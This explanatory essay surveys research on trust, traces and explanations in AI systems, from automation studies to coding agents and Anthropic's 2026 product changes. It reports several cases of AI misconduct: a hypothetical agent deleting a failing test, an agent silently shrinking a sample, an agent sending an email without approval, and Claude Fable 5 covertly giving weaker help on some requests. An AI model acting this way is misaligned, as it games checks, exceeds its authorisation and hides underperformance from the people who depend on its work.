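# Why trust in AI systems depends on understanding what they did

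## What do trust, trace and explanation mean here?

Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study trust in artificial intelligence. They want to know what makes people willing to depend on a system whose workings they cannot see, whether an explanation of its behaviour changes that willingness, and whether the system deserves the trust it gets. Much of the older work is about autopilots and factory controllers. The newer work is about machine learning, and lately about language models that carry out long tasks on their own and produce more records than most people will read.

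Suppose a developer at an online shop learns that some customers pay sales tax twice. She gives the problem to a coding agent (a language model that acts in many steps by using tools such as files, commands and web pages) and goes to a meeting. When she comes back an hour later, the agent has finished and left a short message saying that it found the cause and changed eleven files, and that all tests pass. She can release the new code to customers immediately or check it first, which might take most of the afternoon.

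Many people now face this choice. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) found that 73% of developers who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. An hour is a long time for an agent to run alone, though. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median run of its coding agent, Claude Code, at about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, roughly one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure three months earlier.

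Trust is the developer's willingness to depend on the agent when a wrong result would have bad consequences for her, in this case refunds and an unpleasant talk with the finance department. Reliance is the act of depending on it, by releasing its code, following its advice, or handing it the next bug. She might release code she doubts because the shop is losing money every hour, or check code she trusts completely because company rules require it.

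Scholars disagree about whether trust is an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, which can be a machine or a person, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The most widely used definition at the time, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, made trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is one step closer to action. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They warn that defining trust as an intention or a behaviour risks confusing it with workload or self-confidence, which also affect what people do. The warning applies to the willingness definition too, but it applies most strongly to treating every accepted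 output as a sign of trust.

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) defines trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as an attitude of the user, with no guarantee that the two match. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

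Appropriate trust means trusting the system where it is right and distrusting it where it is wrong. The correct overall level of trust is not enough. If an agent gets nine repairs in ten right and a developer accepts nine in ten at random, her acceptance rate matches the agent's accuracy, but she still accepts 90% of the bad repairs. To do better, she needs some way to tell good repairs from bad ones. Lee and See call part of this functional specificity. For example, she might trust the agent with rounding errors but distrust it with the customer database.

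Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does and has done. In her case, the agent's last thirty repairs have held. Process is how the automation operates and whether that suits the job. She has noticed that the agent reproduces a bug before changing anything, as a careful engineer would. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the present use falls within their intent. They built this agent to repair software, so asking it whether the shop owes back taxes would fall outside that intent. Purpose also involves the people behind the product, and Duenser and Douglas note that users may be trusting or distrusting the developers more than the system itself.

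Explanations mostly concern process, so a long enough record of success can give good grounds for trust without any explanation. Lee and See do argue that trust with only one basis can be fragile, and that trust based on an understanding of motives survives better than trust based on reliability alone. But part of their support comes from research on close human relationships, and it is not obvious how much of that research applies to a coding agent.

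### Traces, explanations and mental models

A trace is a record of a system's inputs, steps, actions and outputs on one occasion. For the tax bug, it lists in order every file the agent opened, every command it ran with the result, and every edit it made. Many language models also write intermediate text before they answer, which is called the reasoning trace. The message the developer found after her meeting is the agent's self-report. It is new text describing the work, and she can only tell whether it matches the trace by checking the trace itself.

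A trace can show what an agent did without explaining why. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) write in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* that the first explanations from such systems were raw reasoning traces, which assumed a user who could follow the technical detail. Other researchers called these "naïve explanations", and Rosenfeld and Richardson think they are best suited to debugging. The developer's trace might show that the agent deleted a test forty minutes in, with the time and the command, but not the reason.

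A local explanation would answer that question, because it gives an account of why a system produced one particular output or action. For example, the agent deleted the test because the test expected the doubled tax. A global explanation gives the user an account of how the system behaves in general, for example that the agent removes any test that contradicts its instructions. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, illustrates the difference with an app that identifies plants. Telling the user that a plant is probably poison oak because of certain features is a local explanation, while telling her that the app goes by colour, leaf shape and other factors is a global one.

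Rosenfeld and Richardson write the distinction in symbols. Let *L* be the algorithm that a system has learned from a set of records *R*, each with features *F* (age, height and weight, say), in order to predict targets *T*. An interpretation *I* takes all of this as input and returns a representation of the logic in *L*. The user's explanation *E* is then

*E* = *I*(*L*(*R* × *F*, *T*)).

That is the global case, which covers every record and every outcome. For a local explanation, a single record *r* and its outcome *t* replace *R* and *T*. In this scheme, *I* is the account on the screen and *E* is the understanding the user ends up with.

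Distinguishing *I* from *L* lets us define faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output. An explanation can be clear and convincing but have little to do with *L*. Rosenfeld and Richardson reserve the word "justification" for an argument that a decision is correct, which needs no connection to the system's logic. For example, "the test was redundant" might be a good reason to delete a test without being the reason the system deleted it.

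A mental model is the user's own general theory of how the system behaves, right or wrong. A global explanation may help form it, but so do months of use, colleagues' stories and advertising. The developer may have believed, without ever putting it into words, that the agent never touches tests. Nothing had contradicted her so far. When she finds the deletion, she experiences an expectation violation, a gap between the result she expected and the one she got. Rosenfeld and Richardson credit Roger Schank, an early AI researcher, with the view that the purpose of explanations is to deal with events that don't fit a person's internal model of the world.

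Local and global explanations are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Google PAIR describes a restaurant app that recommends only Italian food to someone who rarely eats it. The user is in Little Italy in New York, and the app explains that it only recommends places within one block. From this she learns both why she got these recommendations and a rule she can apply in other parts of town.

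### How studies measure trust

Researchers cannot observe willingness directly, so they either ask people about it or watch what they do.

Studies that ask people how much they trust a system usually use a rating scale. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who had used an AI system to check facts rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover the system's competence, its honesty ("I would characterise the AI system as honest"), the developers' good intentions, and the participant's readiness to act on what the system provides. One begins "I can always rely on the AI system". Someone with appropriate trust in a fallible system should disagree with that, which would lower their trust score. Other studies use the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, its three-item short form, or a single question.

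Behavioural measures are more varied. Some come from economics. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to an AI. The amount sent tripled and the AI decided how much to give back, so the number of points sent was the measure of trust. Most studies of decisions count how often people accept advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 of these studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that the two most common counts, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, do not account for whether the advice was correct.

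To find out whether people rely on the right advice, 20 of the 22 studies had them answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. One scheme, which ten of the studies use, looks only at the cases where one side starts out right and the other wrong:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
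| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect reliance on the AI |

The scheme excludes cases where the person and the AI both start out right or both start out wrong, because accepting the AI's answer in those cases may only mean that the two already agreed. The design is sensible, but 20 of the studies tested laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks they had no stake in, and seven used a simulated AI.

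A natural way to measure trust in agents is to count how often users let them act without approval. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn this off. Anthropic found full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions among newer users and in more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some users may just be adjusting the settings to their taste. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, and I don't think a single trust number could capture that change.

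People's trust ratings often don't match their behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the automation literature and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low. In Lee and See's chain, time, effort and workload all come between an attitude and an act, which may explain the low correlation. Availability also affects reliance. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more but relied on AI more. One student explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

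The timing and wording of questionnaires also make trust hard to measure. People fill them in afterwards, and *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) points out that such answers may miss how trust changed from moment to moment. Stack Overflow's yearly survey of developers illustrates the problem with wording. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that in the 2025 survey, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76%, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) put the share with some trust in AI output at 87%, up from 31% the year before. Some of that rise may be real, but four of the six answers offered in 2026 began with "I trust it". The most popular, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". That is barely trust in the sense of willingness to depend, since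 a person who verifies the output has stopped depending on it. Only 7% trusted AI with important work decisions.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues that a high or low trust score cannot establish good judgement, because good judgement depends on whether a person's trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether their action fits the risk.

### The running hypothesis

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) says the field's "running hypothesis" is that users will better understand systems that are more transparent, interpretable or explainable, and will therefore trust them more. The idea goes back to expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. Their builders already wanted them to clearly explain a complex process, and Miller describes the present interest as a revival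 after a long lull.

The hypothesis has two steps, and either can fail. An explanation may produce no understanding, as when the developer scrolls through a thousand lines of trace and still doesn't know what the agent did. Or it may produce understanding that should lower trust. If she learns that the agent guessed at the tax rule, she understands the agent better but should rely on it less. The hypothesis predicts that trust will rise, but appropriate trust must also be able to fall.

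Duenser and Douglas examined what 172 papers on AI ethics principles said about trust. Of these, 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability, and many assumed that these would build trust. Where the papers had evidence, it did not clearly establish when that happens. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation between trust and explainability across 90 studies.

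Another objection is that the hypothesis gets the relation backwards. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance precisely when fully understanding the automation is impractical. Duenser and Douglas report a similar view, that transparency reduces risk and uncertainty and so reduces the need for trust. On this view, a developer who has read and understood every edit no longer needs to trust the agent. But I think almost nobody reads every edit, and a developer with only partial understanding still has to take a lot on trust.

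Miller also makes a narrower claim, based on the AI literature, that users lose trust when they cannot understand traces of a system's behaviour or its decisions. He uses this to justify focusing on explanations of particular events over general theories of the system.

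## Does trust fall when people cannot follow what a system did?

Some early evidence for Miller's claim comes from CALO, an office assistant that the US defence research agency DARPA funded in the 2000s. CALO learned from its user and carried out chores with several steps, such as buying a laptop, which meant collecting three quotes, getting a form signed and sending an order to the purchasing department. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues) describes interviews with ten people who had used CALO for about two weeks. Most were wary of it, whatever their technical background. They mistrusted results when they couldn't see the reasoning behind them, and they tried to verify even results that looked reasonable. *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) identifies eight themes in the users'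 comments and concludes that explanations could address most of their concerns about trust.

These interviews show what users said they wanted, but not whether explanations would have raised their trust. The interviewers were building an explanation tool for CALO, and they told the ten users in advance that the questions would cover trust and understanding. They also had no comparison group.

Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, compared two groups of people using a program called AutoCoder. The 15 participants, all postgraduates or university staff, had to label the segments of an interview transcript by topic, a routine job in social research. Each person labelled three segments by hand, then AutoCoder labelled the rest and the person accepted or corrected its labels, which took 60 to 90 minutes in all. One group could see an explanation of AutoCoder's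 choices, based on the words and punctuation in the segment, while the other saw only the labels. At regular intervals, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted AutoCoder to help with the remaining segments.

The first rating came before AutoCoder had labelled anything, so it measured how willing people were to trust an unfamiliar tool. With explanations, trust rose until the middle of the task and then fell back to its starting level. Without explanations, trust declined from the first rating onward.

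The participants thought aloud as they worked, and the two groups gave different reasons. Those with explanations mostly talked about how good AutoCoder was. When trust was at its peak, one man said it was "really, really getting there", and he later said that things had started to go wrong and he had become less confident in it. Those without explanations talked about not understanding it. One said, "I just don't understand why it's making the decisions it's making," and later added that he didn't expect it to be perfect but still didn't know how it worked. The late fall in trust in the group with explanations could well be a good thing, because people should trust a program less when its work gets worse. But Holliday and colleagues don't report how accurate the labels were, so nobody can tell whether those participants were right to trust it less.

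The groups did not differ significantly in overall trust. Holliday and colleagues reasonably reply that a single rating at the end would have hidden the different paths trust took during the session. But they show the paths of only four people, two from each group, chosen because their comments were the most illuminating. They call these four representative but give no group averages. The instruction to say why they thought the system was doing what it was doing may also have affected participants' trust, since this is awkward to keep doing for an hour when the screen gives no reasons. In ordinary work, the lack of an explanation might have bothered them less.

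### Handing work to agents

AutoCoder's mistakes were easy to correct because the user saw every label, but an agent that works alone for hours makes many choices its user never sees. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or nearly so, on runs lasting from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why, and all said they delegated more when they could see that its decisions were relevant and productive for their research question, and less when they couldn't.

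One researcher described "forks in the road" where the agent could have made five different decisions and picked one as a matter of taste without telling him. Hidden decisions had already caused him problems, and he had become less willing to give agents long tasks. Another researcher's agent sometimes listed its options with the reasons for each, and the researcher then followed its top recommendation 80% of the time.

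This is the most direct evidence about agents, and the agreement among all 12 is striking. But the interviews are about reliance, as people remembered it. The 80% counts only agreement, so it doesn't show whether the recommendations were right. And "seeing that decisions were relevant and productive" combines seeing the decisions with approving of them. A researcher who could see that an agent was making bad decisions would presumably rely on it less too.

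Another, more basic problem for the strong form of the claim is that all of these people kept using agents almost every day, even though none of them could fully follow what their agents did. Those who pulled back seem to have done so by giving their agents shorter or safer jobs.

Their caution was reasonable, though. One researcher discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. In another case, one wrong condition in the code invalidated an experiment, and the researcher caught it only because they knew the field well enough to suspect the result. A third had checked that the agent followed the plan, but later found that it had carried out part of it incorrectly. All three needed to see the agent's choices because the finished work looked fine.

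In a study published in July 2026, trust fell for what may be a different reason. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. The documents were fictitious and the email account was a test account. After each task the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, four of which appear here as averages:

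| Task | Success | Trust | Understood beforehand what it would do | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 2.40 |

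Trust was lowest for the email, significantly lower than for every other task except the schedule. The agent had sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students raised this in their comments. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought a person should have reviewed it first.

Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. In their account, the students understood what the agent had done and mostly thought it had done it well, but wouldn't have authorised it. The researchers contrast this with automation surprise, a term from aircraft cockpit research for cases where the operator can't work out what the system did or why. If they are right, trust can fall sharply even when people understand what the system did, and the remedy is a confirmation button, since no explanation would help.

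Pochampally and colleagues may be right, but their data don't settle the question. They point out that students' understanding of what the agent would do did not differ significantly between tasks. Yet average understanding was 0.8 points lower for sending the email than for finding the deadline, exactly the same drop as in trust. Students' answers varied more about understanding than about trust, and with only 20 students a real difference could easily go undetected. The understanding question was also about predicting the agent's actions, so it doesn't measure whether students could follow them afterwards. Finally, the email's success rating was well below those of the other tasks, so disappointment with the result could explain part of the drop in trust. The researchers themselves warn that the email task differed from the others in several ways.

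The internship task does not easily fit a simple link between understanding and trust. It had the highest trust of the five tasks but the second-lowest understanding. Trust was probably high because a student can read a recommendation and ignore it. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file in their folder without telling them, but average trust stayed about as high as for the other harmless tasks.

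### When a product hides its activity

Studies like these give people a system to use for an hour or ask them to recall past experiences with one. In 2026, Anthropic made several changes that hid some of what its products did, and users reacted publicly.

In February, Claude Code stopped listing the files it read and showed only a count, such as "Read 3 files". Boris Cherny, who leads the product, explained the change on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He wrote that the agent could at first work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but now it often ran for minutes, hours or even days, and the output could overwhelm people. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and he said most users preferred it. Those who wanted the file names could turn on "verbose mode".

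Many of the replies were hostile, but some gave practical reasons. A chief technology officer wrote that in a large codebase, files with "payment" in their names may belong to different parts of the business. This person wanted to see in the first three seconds that the agent was looking in the right place before moving on to something else. A brief look at the trace lets such a user stop watching. Another commenter used a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, and so couldn't skim the longer output. This commenter wrote, "Sighted users lost convenience. I lost the ability to trust the tool."

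That is a very direct statement of the claim, but it comes from one person in a thread that attracted people who were already annoyed. Cherny gave no figures for the satisfied majority. One commenter even wanted an option to hide all the code and said summaries, plans, decisions and questions would be enough.

Anthropic also stopped showing the model's reasoning trace in Claude Code. Cherny, posting as bcherny, said that most people don't look at it and that hiding it made responses faster. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that heavy users began to complain that the agent had become careless. It describes a widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, which found that Claude Code now read less before editing files. The analysis linked this to a drop in "thinking" and concluded that Claude "cannot be trusted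 to perform complex engineering". Cherny replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the reasoning without reducing it.

However, Anthropic had also lowered the default "effort" setting in early March, so users had some reason to suspect that the model was doing less. Without the trace, it was harder to tell whether the model was thinking less or just showing less of its thinking. Still, users were mainly complaining about bad work, and people who think a tool has become worse will trust it less whether or not they can read its reasoning.

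The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June was about concealed limits on the model's help. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. According to that paragraph, the model would deliberately give weaker help when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours of the release, researchers and developers protested, and some called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

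Fable 5 also had limits on cybersecurity and biology, but it showed a notice when it passed those requests to a weaker model. Critics concentrated on the hidden limits, though the comparison is rough because some of them objected to any restriction on research. Because those limits were hidden, a user who got a poor answer about training a model couldn't know whether Fable 5 had tried and failed or had held back. Open refusals would not have raised this doubt about its other answers.

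People also objected only after somebody had read the system card. Before then, users were even less able to follow the model's behaviour, because they didn't know there was anything to follow, but they had no reason to trust it less. So opacity lowers trust only when people notice it. Much of the anger was at Anthropic, which fits Duenser and Douglas's point that distrust of a system is often distrust of its developers.

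### Trust without understanding

Plenty of people trust systems they don't understand, usually because the systems work. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Cat Wu of the Claude Code team how her work had changed, she recalled that in the early days she read every permission prompt extremely carefully and frequently said no. Cherny wrote in the Hacker News thread that the latest model got much of his code right at the first attempt. Both have a commercial interest in the product, but Anthropic's usage figures suggest that customers also become more trusting with experience. Experienced users turn on full auto-approval about twice as often as newer ones.

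People can also trust a system without understanding it. Duenser and Douglas describe procedural trust, which relies on rules and formal checks. Most airline passengers couldn't explain how the autopilot works, but they know that someone inspects the aircraft and licenses the pilots. Duenser and Douglas also describe affinitive trust, an emotional response that can come from a comforting interface or a sense that the maker shares one's values. Affinitive trust is easy to produce and may have little to do with whether the system works.

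Their review also helps explain why the link between explanation and trust looks stronger in the literature than it is. Many of the papers covered technical questions, such as how to work out which features contributed to an output, and never checked whether users understood the result. The papers also rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate. Duenser and Douglas note that transparency may even reduce trust in some cases.

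Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that people may not trust even an accurate system with a clear explanation, because trust also depends on their interests, goals, resources and aversion to risk. Two doctors could have the same diagnostic model, record of its accuracy and explanation of its output, yet only one might act on it. Páez concludes that "there is no simple correlation between explanation and trust". However, his definition of trust includes the decision to act, so part of what he describes is reliance. The doctor who does not act may believe the model just as much but have more to lose.

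A more radical argument is that people need trust precisely because explanation runs out. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search. The explainer knows *n* concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener already knows *k* of the others. To succeed, the explainer must find one of these shared concepts and build a path from it to the new one. In the simplest version every concept connects to every other, so any shared concept will do, and the explainer tries them one at a time. The expected number of attempts is then

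*n* / (*k* + 1).

With 1,000 concepts of which 9 are shared, an explanation takes 100 attempts on average. With 99 shared, it takes 10.

But neither side knows *k*, and every failed attempt is a sign that it may be small. If they start out thinking that every possible value is equally likely, they should put the chance of success at one in two for the first attempt, one in three after one failure and one in ten after eight failures. At some point the expected benefit of another attempt no longer justifies the effort, and it is rational to stop, even if there is a shared concept they haven't found. This can happen even when both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. If the listener still wants to use the information, she has to take it on trust.

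In the model, the explainer can't ask the listener what she already knows, as a real explainer can, so explaining is harder than it has to be. People also won't necessarily trust what they can't get explained, since they can test the output or refuse to use it. But the argument does show that better explanations won't always remove the need for trust. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute for understanding, because people who accept something without understanding it can't adapt it or pass it on properly. They also worry that language models will win trust with convincing but spurious explanations, and that people may then stop asking for real ones.

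### How strong is the dependence?

People can trust a system without following what it did. Many rely every day on agents whose decisions they can't reconstruct, and it would be odd to say that none of them trusts the agent at all. But it is plausible that people who notice they can't follow a system often trust it less, and delegate less to it, than they otherwise would. Users have been saying so since CALO. Most of the evidence is self-reported, though, and the one comparison between people with and without explanations, in the AutoCoder study, found no significant difference in overall trust.

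Trust probably depends much less on following what a system did when people can easily check the result another way. The developer with the tax bug can place a test order and see whether the shop charges tax once or twice, without reading a trace. The researcher whose agent used 20 samples had no such test. The output looked much as it would have with 2,000, so the error was visible only in the agent's choices, and anyone who couldn't see those had to rely on the agent's past record. A new user has no record to go on. If this is right, being unable to follow a system should hurt trust most when the user is new and the result is hard to check. None of these studies varied how easy the result was to check while holding everything else constant, so this is a guess from a handful of cases.

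## When does an explanation win trust back after a surprise?

How much an explanation matters to someone also depends on whether the result surprised them. The developer with the tax bug might never have opened the trace if nothing had looked odd. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that when people who generally trust a household robot ask it for an explanation, it is probably because the robot did something they didn't expect. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) turns this into a rule for the robot's software. For each action, the software keeps a list of the actions the user expects next, and the robot explains an action only when it isn't on the list. If the list starts empty, the robot explains every action the first time.

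Studies of explanation and trust often reach different conclusions, and one reason could be that only surprised people pay attention to explanations. If so, an experiment that mostly gives people what they expected will show no effect from explanations. Two small experiments, one on peer grading and one on a program that estimates emotions, looked at surprised and unsurprised people separately. Surprise mattered in both, but the results seem to conflict on which kind of explanation helps.

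### Why surprise should matter

The theory comes from research on how people deal with one another. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises the work of Judee Burgoon, who studied what happens when someone in a conversation behaves unexpectedly. She argues that unexpected behaviour draws attention and makes people more conscious of whether it was good or bad. A pleasant surprise can therefore improve an opinion more than good behaviour that was expected. By the same reasoning, an unpleasant surprise should do more damage than an expected disappointment.

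Surprise should also change how people read explanations. In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model of persuasion, people either think carefully about what an argument says (the central route) or rely on shortcuts, such as the argument's length, the speaker's attractiveness or their own mood (the peripheral route). Someone who got the expected result from an AI system has little reason to read the explanation carefully, and may only notice that there is one. If the result is strange, they want to know whether anything justifies it, so the content of the explanation starts to matter.

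Procedural justice theory holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure behind it was fair. A losing candidate, for example, may accept an election result after watching the count. An explanation might therefore restore a disappointed user's trust by showing that the system followed a fair procedure, even though the outcome stays the same.

### The disappointed students

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) starts with a dispute over homework grades in a large university class. Each teaching assistant marked a different group of students, and some were harsher than others. The students with harsh markers were upset until the instructor told them that a statistical adjustment would make the grades fair. They became upset again when the instructor released the original grades alongside the adjusted ones.

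Kizilcec reproduced this sequence in an online course where learners graded one another's essays. The 103 learners in the analysis also graded their own essays, which showed what grades they thought their work deserved. An algorithm then combined the peers' grades and corrected for graders who were too generous, too strict or unreliable.

Each learner saw one of three messages, assigned at random. The low-information message gave the grade and said that it came from the learner's peers. The medium one added that a statistical procedure, "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", had estimated the graders' bias and accuracy and adjusted the grade for them. The procedure's name probably meant little to most learners. The high-information message included all of this plus the individual grades from peers and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

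On the same page, learners answered questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Their trust score was the average of the four answers, from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if they had given themselves a grade more than two points above the one they received.

| Information | Trust of disappointed learners | Trust of satisfied learners | Gap |
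|---|---|---|---|
| Low: grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Medium: grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| High: grade, procedure and peers' grades | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

Explaining the procedure closed the trust gap between disappointed and satisfied learners, but adding the peers' grades reopened it. This result doesn't depend on the two-point cutoff. At the low and high levels, trust fell as the difference between expected and received grades grew, with correlations of −0.59 and −0.55. At the medium level, there was no detectable correlation.

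However, about two fifths of the narrowing of the gap came from learners who were satisfied with their grade and trusted the system less when the grade came with an explanation. Between the low and medium levels of information, trust rose by 0.70 among disappointed learners and fell by 0.48 among satisfied ones. Averaged over all learners, the level of information made no significant difference to trust.

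Kizilcec writes that the attitudes of satisfied learners did not vary with transparency, but the sample is too small to establish that. The published statistics imply that most groups had roughly 15 to 20 people. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests that chance could explain either the rise in trust among disappointed learners or the fall among satisfied ones. The evidence is stronger that the extra data did harm, because disappointed learners' trust dropped from 3.72 to 2.77 when they also saw their peers' grades, than that the explanation helped.

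The trust score also has problems. One of its four questions is about how well the learner understands the grading, so an explanation can raise the score without making anyone more willing to depend on the system. Another is about the peers, who are not part of the algorithm. None of the four is about whether the learner would accept another grade from the system.

Kizilcec also didn't measure whether anybody read the explanations, so the idea that satisfied learners skimmed them while disappointed learners studied them is an inference from the scores. If trust really fell among satisfied learners, that counts somewhat against the idea, although statistical jargon can put off even a person who skims. Surprise does not always make people read an explanation. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), most participants questioned an AI system that disagreed with them, but some who were confident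 in their own judgement lost trust in it and would not have checked its explanation.

### The emotion meter

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied the E-meter, a program that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. They trained it on 6,249 short texts about daily experiences, whose writers had rated their own moods, and kept the 600 words that best predicted those ratings. Each word has a fixed weight, regardless of context. As the user types, the program looks up each word and updates its overall estimate, shown as a coloured gauge. On average, the estimate differs from the writer's own rating by about 16 points out of 100.

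One version showed only the gauge. The other also highlighted the words the program recognised, in green for positive and orange or red for negative. Because the program only adds up word weights, the highlighting shows almost everything about how it works, which few explanations of modern AI systems do.

In the first study, 12 students thought aloud while writing about a recent emotional experience. Six had the highlighting from the start. The other six saw only the gauge until they had finished, and some of them were baffled. One wondered whether the program was reacting to tone of voice. Another called it inaccurate and untrustworthy. The highlighting didn't correct the score, but it helped this student work out that the program had scored "my best friend getting arrested" too positively because of the words "my best friend".

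The highlighting had the opposite effect on a student who had assumed the program compared the number of positive and negative words. This assumption was close to the truth, but the colours didn't seem to fit it. "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart," the student said.

The second study had 41 online workers, who used one version only. Springer and Whittaker measured expectation violation as the difference between how positive a user thought their own writing was and how positive the program seemed to find it. Without highlighting, the correlation between this difference and perceived accuracy was −0.898, which means that people judged the program almost entirely by whether it agreed with them. With highlighting it was −0.175, too weak to distinguish from zero. The second figure comes from only 18 people and is very imprecise, but the difference between the two is much larger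 than chance would normally produce. (*What Are You Hiding?* (2018) gives the same −0.175, apparently from the same users, so it should not count as a second confirmation.)

Springer and Whittaker conclude that highlighting raised perceived accuracy for users whose expectations the program violated and lowered it for the rest. The correlations show only that perceived accuracy was no longer related to surprise when users saw the highlighting. This could happen because surprised users rated the program as more accurate, because the others rated it as less accurate, or both. The evidence for both comes from a regression whose published coefficients, standard errors and p-values are inconsistent with each other, and from what users wrote afterwards.

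Those comments are good evidence of the harm. Users who thought the overall score was about right still objected to individual words, or to the fact that the program "cannot understand context". The evidence of the benefit is weaker. The paper quotes two people as reassured by the highlighting. One of them thought the program "did a good job on the whole" but had also complained that it read "I was not thrilled" as very positive, so the details could evidently both annoy and reassure the same person.

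The comments suggest that the harm arose because the highlighting showed people mistakes they couldn't see from the gauge, which lowered their opinion of the program's accuracy. A more complicated explanation from Springer and Whittaker may also be part of it. They cite the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose experimenters exasperated people by answering "How are you?" with a question about whether they meant health, finances or peace of mind. On this view, people expect explanations when something has gone wrong, so an unneeded one can make a user suspect a problem.

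### Why the two experiments disagree

In the grading experiment, a general account of the procedure seemed to help disappointed people, but adding data about their own case undid the gain. In the emotion experiment, details about the user's own text helped surprised people. The designs don't allow a straight comparison, so these results don't establish that the first experiment favours global explanations and the second local ones. Every learner who saw the peers' grades also saw the account of the procedure, and no E-meter user got a written account of the procedure without the coloured words.

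The findings probably differ because the coloured words explained both the procedure and the individual case. After a few sentences, a user could see that the E-meter scored one word at a time, much as the visitor to Little Italy could learn the restaurant app's rule from a single recommendation. The peers' grades showed learners what went into the algorithm and what came out, but not how it decided that one grader was harsh and another unreliable. Perhaps details about a case help surprised people when they make the procedure easier to understand, and hurt otherwise. Learners rated their own understanding lower with the peers' grades than without them, while most people with highlighting formed a clear idea of how the E-meter worked, though one user looked at the colours and said, "I don't see a pattern at all".

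The stakes also differed. The grade counted towards a course certificate and was a judgement of the learner's own work. Kizilcec suggests that seeing the peers' grades may have drawn learners' attention away from the fair procedure and back to the disappointing result. A learner who sees that one peer gave a much lower grade than the others can also blame that peer. An E-meter user had no such grievance, since the program awarded nothing and its mistakes did the user no harm. Procedural justice theory does little to explain such a case.

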